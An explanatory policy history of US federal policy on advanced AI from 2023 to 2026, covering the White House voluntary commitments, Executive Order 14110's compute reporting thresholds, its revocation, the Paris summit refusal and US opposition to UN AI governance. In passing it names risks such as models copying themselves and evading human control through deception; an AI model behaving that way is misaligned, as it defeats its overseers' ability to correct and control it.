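# US federal policy on advanced AI, 2023–2026: from voluntary company commitments to opposing binding international rules

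## What the Biden administration asked of AI companies and of other countries

Two US administrations set different federal policies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from 2023 to 2026. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House obtained public promises on safety from seven AI companies, and that October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government on those models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A month later the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and in September 2026 US officials told the UN General Assembly that they reject any global scheme to control AI. Most of this policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

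The instruments in this history differ in legal force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make, and no law sets a penalty for breaking it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it must rest on existing law. A non-binding declaration is a text that governments endorse politically without taking on legal duties. A treaty creates binding international rules, but a state usually has to ratify it, not just sign it, to be bound.

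| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in law; the company's reputation is at stake | Nobody directly; consumer-protection agencies may act on a false public claim | The company drops or rewrites it |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and companies where an existing statute allows | The agencies, using powers from that statute | A later president revokes it |
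| Non-binding declaration | Nobody in law | Nobody; other governments can complain | Governments stop following it |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | The other parties, and national courts where domestic law allows | A state withdraws under the treaty's terms |

These measures differ in whether they are voluntary or binding, and in whether they are domestic or international. The Biden administration imposed binding duties on companies at home while refusing any treaty about those duties, and it signed a treaty that imposed no duties on US companies.

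### The commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight of them under the headings of safety, security and trust.

The first is red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The companies promised to do this themselves and to bring in independent experts for every major public release within scope. They also promised to give significant attention to several dangers: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias and discrimination.

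The wording on information sharing is softer. The companies agreed to "work toward" exchanging information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. More concretely, they promised to set up or join a forum for shared standards, but no company promised to give the government any particular test result.

Third, the companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies would restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. This promise applies to proprietary and unreleased weights, so it does not stop a company from publishing its weights. Fourth, the companies would offer outsiders bounties or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounty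 programmes.

The fifth promise concerns watermarking and provenance data, which help people tell whether a machine made a picture or recording. It covers audio and visual content but not text, and it excludes material that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that produced the content but need not identify the user. Companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given item.

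In the last three commitments, the companies promise to report publicly on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests, to research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The reporting promise is fairly specific, but the research promise is much looser and commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children.

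Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Read literally, this excluded those models and any later one that only matched them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the White House changed the threshold in September 2023 to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Eight companies joined at that point: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

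The White House described the companies' voluntary commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Whether anyone could enforce the promises

The White House attached no penalty to the commitments and created no body to monitor them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, still offered a legal route to enforcement because it can act against deceptive business practices. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) argues that executives made public claims when they affirmed eight published principles at the White House, and that the FTC could treat breaking one as deception. There is decent precedent for this, as the agency had already brought numerous cases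 against companies that falsely claimed to follow the US–EU Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for data transfers, which were also voluntary. The states have almost identical powers to act against deceptive practices.

The FTC took a similar position in January 2024, when its staff wrote that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". But a pledge to the White House is not obviously a commitment to customers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the legal test as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that promised outside testing and did none might well fail that test. It is much harder to show that a company did not "work toward" sharing information, or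 that a chatbot subscriber relied on its insider-threat programme. The law firm Kelley Drye concedes that the wording is loose and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. The theory therefore has less backing from judges than the number of cases suggests.

Deception law also does little about a company that openly changes its promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this central to its criticism of voluntary commitments: frontier developers revise them unilaterally, answer to no forum for their safety decisions, and face pressure to cut safety spending when a rival does. The paper also acknowledges that these companies have built more testing and safety infrastructure than any law required.

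### How far the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues did the most systematic check of whether companies kept their promises to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

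The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the earlier group's existing business better.

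Security of model weights was the weakest area. The average for the 16 companies is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and 100% in the table of results. With either score, at least ten companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators. Bounties for outside reports also scored poorly, at 34%.

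Some high scores overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many got those points because they make no audio or visual models. Among the eight that make them, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

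A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which is not proof that the company broke it. Apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep secret how they guard their models' weights. In other places the scoring is generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but the researchers note that the market rewards this anyway.

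The study is therefore better evidence about the design of the commitments than about the conduct of any one company. For about half of the commitments, outsiders with a detailed rubric and hundreds of documents could not tell more than a year later whether the companies had kept them.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden went further on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order directed the work of federal agencies, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies. Biden needed statutory authority for that section, so he used the Defense Production Act, which a Mercatus Center paper describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to secure the national defence.

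*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples given were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the finished product had safeguards.

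Such a company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training runs, who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected the training runs and weights. It also had to hand over red-team results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, wrote testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests the company had already run on topics such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

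Officials cannot easily measure danger before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. The interim thresholds were:

- for a model, training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) above 10²⁶ operations;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, above 10²³ operations;
- for a cluster, machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second.

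The first and third figures are linked by training time, which is the number of operations divided by the speed the cluster actually achieves. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40% utilisation the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster rule thus covered facilities that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at 40% utilisation would pass it in about 42 minutes.

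Companies that crossed a threshold only had to report, and Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to license a model or block its release. In the same section, Biden also told Commerce to propose rules, under separate emergency powers, requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

This binding domestic rule was the closest Biden came to regulation, but it was fragile because Congress had not written it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nobody undid the voluntary commitments, which were meant to last only until regulation arrived, so they outlasted the order.

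### Declarations, codes and a UN resolution

When the companies made their promises in July 2023, the White House said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". That October, the G7 group of rich democracies produced a voluntary code with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI, on matters such as risk management and transparency. In November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to identify AI risks together and to build national policies on safety testing. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies again made promises of their own. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Samsung of South Korea, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

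The widest agreement came at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, its first on the subject. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) records that the resolution was adopted without a vote. China co-sponsored it, along with 122 other countries, according to DW Akademie's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Much of the text concerns poorer countries' access to the technology. An American Society of International Law note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), points out that the resolution creates no rules, begins no process for drafting a binding instrument and proposes no form of international governance. It also doesn't cover military AI, for which the United States had drafted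 a separate political declaration, also non-binding, that 54 countries had backed by the autumn of 2024.

The Biden administration did not propose binding international limits on the training, capabilities or release of frontier models in any of these texts. In Executive Order 14110, it promised to develop "a framework to manage AI's risks" with allies and to promote safety principles even among competitors, a weaker commitment than a treaty. US diplomats did negotiate one binding agreement on AI, but they worked to exempt private companies from it.

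### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it opens its treaties to countries elsewhere. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The treaty, which the Council of Europe calls "essentially technology-neutral", has no thresholds for computing power or capability.

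Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the treaty negotiations from interviews. US officials wanted a treaty partly so that democracies could agree on what governments should not do with AI, and partly as a tool in the contest with China. But they made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector and contractors acting on its behalf. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. By January 2024 the talks had stalled, and the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States and its allies were threatening not to sign.

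The US technology industry was pressing the same point that month. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), which the trade group sent to the administration, argued that a treaty covering companies would constrain US lawmakers and invite European governments to discriminate against American firms. According to Hoxtell, US negotiators took the official position because Congress had passed no general AI law, which left them little authority to promise anything about private developers, and because they did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. Civil society groups replied that most of the risk to human rights comes from AI that companies design and use, which is a strong objection to leaving companies out of a treaty meant to protect those rights. US negotiators did want the treaty to cover national security uses, so that governments with poor human-rights records could not join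 and then exempt themselves, but the EU and other states refused.

The treaty's final wording, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, is slightly less permissive than Hoxtell implies by describing the outcome as a victory for the opt-in model. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so when it signs or ratifies. It can apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take other appropriate measures. Norway has chosen to apply them directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

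The United States signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention shows no US ratification and no US declaration about private companies. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. Only the European Union, which is not a member, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

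## How the Trump administration reversed course in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section justifies the whole list with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI.

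Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave the reasons that concerned AI. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of the order that Trump had just revoked. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

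### What ended and what survived

The revocation ended the president's instructions to the Commerce Department to collect reports on large models and computing clusters and to propose reporting rules for cloud providers.

The legal powers behind both instructions remained. The Defense Production Act was still law. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the House of Representatives that the national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, which Biden had relied on for the cloud rules, was still in effect (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A later president could therefore bring back much the same duties with a new order.

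Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, because revoking the order did not by itself undo those actions. His science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to identify any policies, regulations or other actions that might conflict with the dominance policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they could. Agencies could continue work begun under Biden if it did not conflict with the new policy.

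Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of its memoranda to match his new AI policy. The memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, governed how federal agencies use and buy AI.

Some of Biden's AI initiatives lasted longer. His order of 14 January 2025 on building AI infrastructure stayed in force until 23 July, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. The Commerce Department also kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI.

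The government could not revoke the companies' voluntary commitments. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had complied by February 2025. But none of them presented its safety framework at that month's summit in Paris, where they talked about innovation and new products instead.

### The Paris declaration and the two refusals

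The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron's government renamed it an "action" summit instead of a "safety" summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100.

The AI Action Summit's closing declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories wanted to widen access to AI, make it environmentally sustainable and steer its effects on jobs. They also wanted it to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and made stronger international cooperation on governance a priority. The practical steps were small: a platform and incubator for public-interest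 AI, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study its effect on employment.

About 60 governments, including China, India and Germany, signed the summit declaration. According to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a *Financial Times* report reprinted by Unique Tokens, the commitments were non-binding, and the United States and Britain had both signed similar declarations at earlier summits.

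The United States declined to explain its objections, the Law Gazette reported, so accounts of them are second-hand. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the *Financial Times* that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS heard much the same, and adds references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a *Times* report during the summit that US officials wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The accounts overlap on the environment and broadly on multilateralism, but no US official confirmed any of them.

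Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

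Not everyone accepted this account. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. One person close to the government told the *Financial Times* that the wording was "too restrictive", which seems to conflict with the complaint that it was too vague. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas suspects that Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington.

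Some people who wanted stronger rules disliked the text too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A country could therefore refuse to sign because it wanted more international governance or because it wanted less. The best evidence of the American position is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave on the summit's second day.

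### Vance's argument

Vance began the 15-minute speech, transcribed in full in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He thought conferences on new technology tended to be too risk-averse, and that AI called for the opposite. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said; it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he did not say which concerns should stay. He never mentioned biological weapons or loss of human control, two of the dangers named in Biden's order.

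His economic argument was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". As evidence he offered a forecast that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half likely to go to the United States, and he credited America's open regulatory environment. He had just listed other American advantages, including chip design and leading algorithms, so the forecast alone cannot show how much of the US lead comes from light regulation.

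Vance also argued that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He presented the administration as protecting start-ups and graduate students, and promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field.

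He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American First World War soldiers as women. He blamed governments, businesses and non-profit organisations for pushing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI. He said his administration would ensure that American AI systems were free of ideological bias and never restricted citizens' right to free speech.

Vance criticized two EU laws. He said the Digital Services Act had created "massive regulations" on taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) left smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users to avoid both. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will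 not accept that".

Vance's warning about regulating AI too early fits the EU AI Act better than either of the laws he named, but he did not mention it. The Act is binding and applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The strictest, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models presumed to pose systemic risk. These are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The first bans had taken effect on 2 February, nine days before Vance spoke, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect that August. Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

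In his last foreign-policy argument, Vance warned that cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, would let those states "dig in and seize your information infrastructure", though he never named China. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking dangerous AI capabilities. The speech combined light rules for American developers with firm control over who could obtain their technology.

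### What it means to refuse a non-binding text

The declaration imposed no legal duties, so opposition to binding rules cannot by itself explain why the United States refused it. The wording was probably part of the reason. Its title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and three weeks earlier Trump had signed an order attacking diversity programmes and climate policy. Worldcrunch concedes that the vocabulary clashed with the administration's but attributes the refusal to "worldview".

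The reported objection to multilateralism supports that reading. Signing would have meant endorsing more coordinated international governance as a goal. Negotiators often start from language that governments have already accepted, so a declaration with no legal force can become the basis for a binding rule. Vance said that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules altogether. He objected to the kind of governance he thought Europe wanted, whether or not it was binding. This is an inference from one speech and several anonymous accounts, but it fits the plan the administration published five months later.

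### The AI Action Plan at home

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. In the plan, the administration writes that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order itself had only required companies to report, so the administration was objecting largely to what might come next, as it had in Paris.

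Several of the plan's proposals would reduce existing regulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send discretionary funding, though the administration said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It would also review every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and seek to change or set aside past orders and settlements that had the same effect. This matters for the voluntary commitments because the FTC's power over deceptive practices was the main federal means of enforcing them.

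The administration still supported testing. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. It also wanted CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the plan relied on cooperation and proposed no new reporting duty to replace the one in Biden's order.

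CAISI also received the more political task of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The US government was to buy large language models only from developers who ensured that their systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This requirement applies to what models produce, and a company can avoid it only by giving up federal contracts.

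### The passage on international bodies

The third part of the plan, on diplomacy, has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists bodies including the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the list also includes the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates web addresses.

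China is only one of the plan's complaints, despite the heading. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the others: "burdensome regulations", and vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. The complaint about China is narrower, and is that its companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Just Security takes the passage to mean that China had interfered in the regulations and codes. However, the plan lists these as separate faults, so a code written entirely by democracies could still be objectionable under it. The Biden White House had promoted an international code in 2023, but two years later the US government was treating even such non-binding codes as part of the problem.

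The plan called for US diplomats to use the country's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. In July 2025 the administration was still willing to argue for its own version of international AI governance, a milder position than the one it took at the UN in 2026.

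The Trump administration expected to achieve more through exports. The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, reprinted with commentary in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), says, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." If that is right, the country whose chips and models everyone uses has less need to win votes in international bodies. The plan's official web version therefore says that the United States must spread American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world and turn its lead into "an enduring global alliance", while stopping adversaries from "free-riding". In the White House (2025) announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was that "the world continues to run on American technology".

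### China's plan, and customers or partners

China published its own plan three days later, on 26 July. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI an "international public good". It names the United Nations as the "main channel" for digital governance and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. It also offers developing countries help with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training.

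The Chinese plan pays more attention to safety as an international matter. It proposes risk assessments, a testing and evaluation system, controls that vary with the level of risk, and sharing information about threats. But it is no more binding than the Paris declaration. It sets no deadlines, compute thresholds or penalties, and it repeatedly uses the phrase "we need to" without specifying which government must act. It also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which any government could cite to oppose outside inspection. It names no other country, though its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" seems to refer to US export controls.

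The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the American plan's effort to counter China in governance bodies, but finds that the plan treats other countries mostly as "either potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance". It also objects that Washington wanted to make those countries dependent on American technology and to threaten allies with penalties if they did not match its export restrictions.

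The best defense of the American plan is that countries short of computing power and good models may gain more from buying working technology than from another declaration. The plan also encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A government that runs such a model on its own machines depends much less on the company that made it. China also has commercial interests, and its offers to developing countries include "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry".

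This answers the criticism about selling better than the criticism about partnership. A country can benefit from American chips and models and still want a say in the rules for that technology. The plan invites other countries to adopt American standards without offering them a role in writing those standards.

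## How the United States opposes global AI rules at the UN and the G20

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration told US diplomats to argue for American approaches to AI in international bodies. Two months later, US diplomats told the United Nations, the largest of those bodies, that it should not govern AI.

The United States has more power to block language on AI at the G20 than in the UN General Assembly. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, so the United States cannot stop a resolution that most of them want. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The G20, which brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, works by consensus, so any member can keep a phrase out of a joint text but needs the others' agreement to add one.

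| Means of opposition | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | Nothing directly, though it warns others not to count on US support | A vote or a meeting |
| Vote against a UN resolution | Any claim that all members agree | Adoption by a majority |
| Withheld signature | A commitment by the US government | Other governments' commitments, or their rules for US companies in their own markets |
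| Low-level attendance | A political deal that needs US ministers in the room | The meeting itself |
| Refusing consensus at the G20 | A joint G20 text | The same text in another forum |
| Rival non-binding text | Possibly some governments' interest in other schemes | Governments joining both |

### From consensus to recorded votes

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the Assembly acted by consensus, so the United States did not block either body by asking for a vote.

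The US position hardened within weeks. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Later in the same Assembly session, US delegates voted against a resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted with them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The resolution was a recommendation and could not create such a regime, so the United States was objecting, as it had in Paris, to what the text might lead to.

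The United States also opposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, which passed in committee by 118 votes to 9. This vote is weaker evidence of a new AI policy, because states with nuclear weapons have other reasons to resist such resolutions. France and Russia also voted against it, according to the United Nations.

The sharpest break came on 12 February 2026, when the US delegate asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the scientific panel. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American to a UN inspection body without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace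 and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement joined by Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel. The American request for a vote prevented a unanimous appointment but did not delay the panel's work.

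The US delegate had also accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies, but this panel reviews existing research and has no power over companies or governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the panel's first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

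The US concern about where the panel might lead is better supported. Secretary-General António Guterres called the appointments "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July he called for a global system to govern AI, and in November he asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. Neither appeal was binding, but both went well beyond collecting evidence.

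Later in February 2026, the United States did endorse the non-binding declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. Kratsios repeated there that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

### Working-level attendance in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part at what Tanner and colleagues call the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. The EU also sent an official rather than a head of government, but its speaker, Roberto Viola, runs the European Commission's department for digital policy.

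The United States sent an adviser, which put its view on the record and kept its ministers out of any bargaining. There was little to block anyway, because the session was a discussion and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. Some participants in a later expert meeting found the talks abstract. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so any decision to continue the dialogue will probably matter more than who attends it.

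The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and access to the technology. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' priorities make it less likely that a UN majority would soon try to restrict frontier models. They also mean that the United States is well placed to sell many governments what they want.

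### Trump's speech and a proposal for mandatory testing

In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. But many speakers in that year's debate treated AI as a question of governance, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. He counted 128 delegations that raised AI, out of 194 that spoke, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

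Now that the president has rejected global governance in a public speech, American diplomats will find it harder to accept even mild wording about it. This may be the speech's main practical effect, since a speech does not change the Assembly's procedures.

By the day of the speech, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, had endorsed a joint declaration calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, NewsIreland.EU reported in *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes what appears to be the same declaration, led by Finland and Norway. In it, 22 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before deployment and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The declaration pointed towards binding rules much more directly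 than the Paris text had, although it was not binding.

Mills writes that the United States, China and Britain all declined to sign. This account needs some caution because the same article wrongly says that the United States never signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. If the article is right about China, Beijing's openness to international oversight is more limited than it looks. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN framework, but a government can favour the UN as a forum and still refuse mandatory testing.

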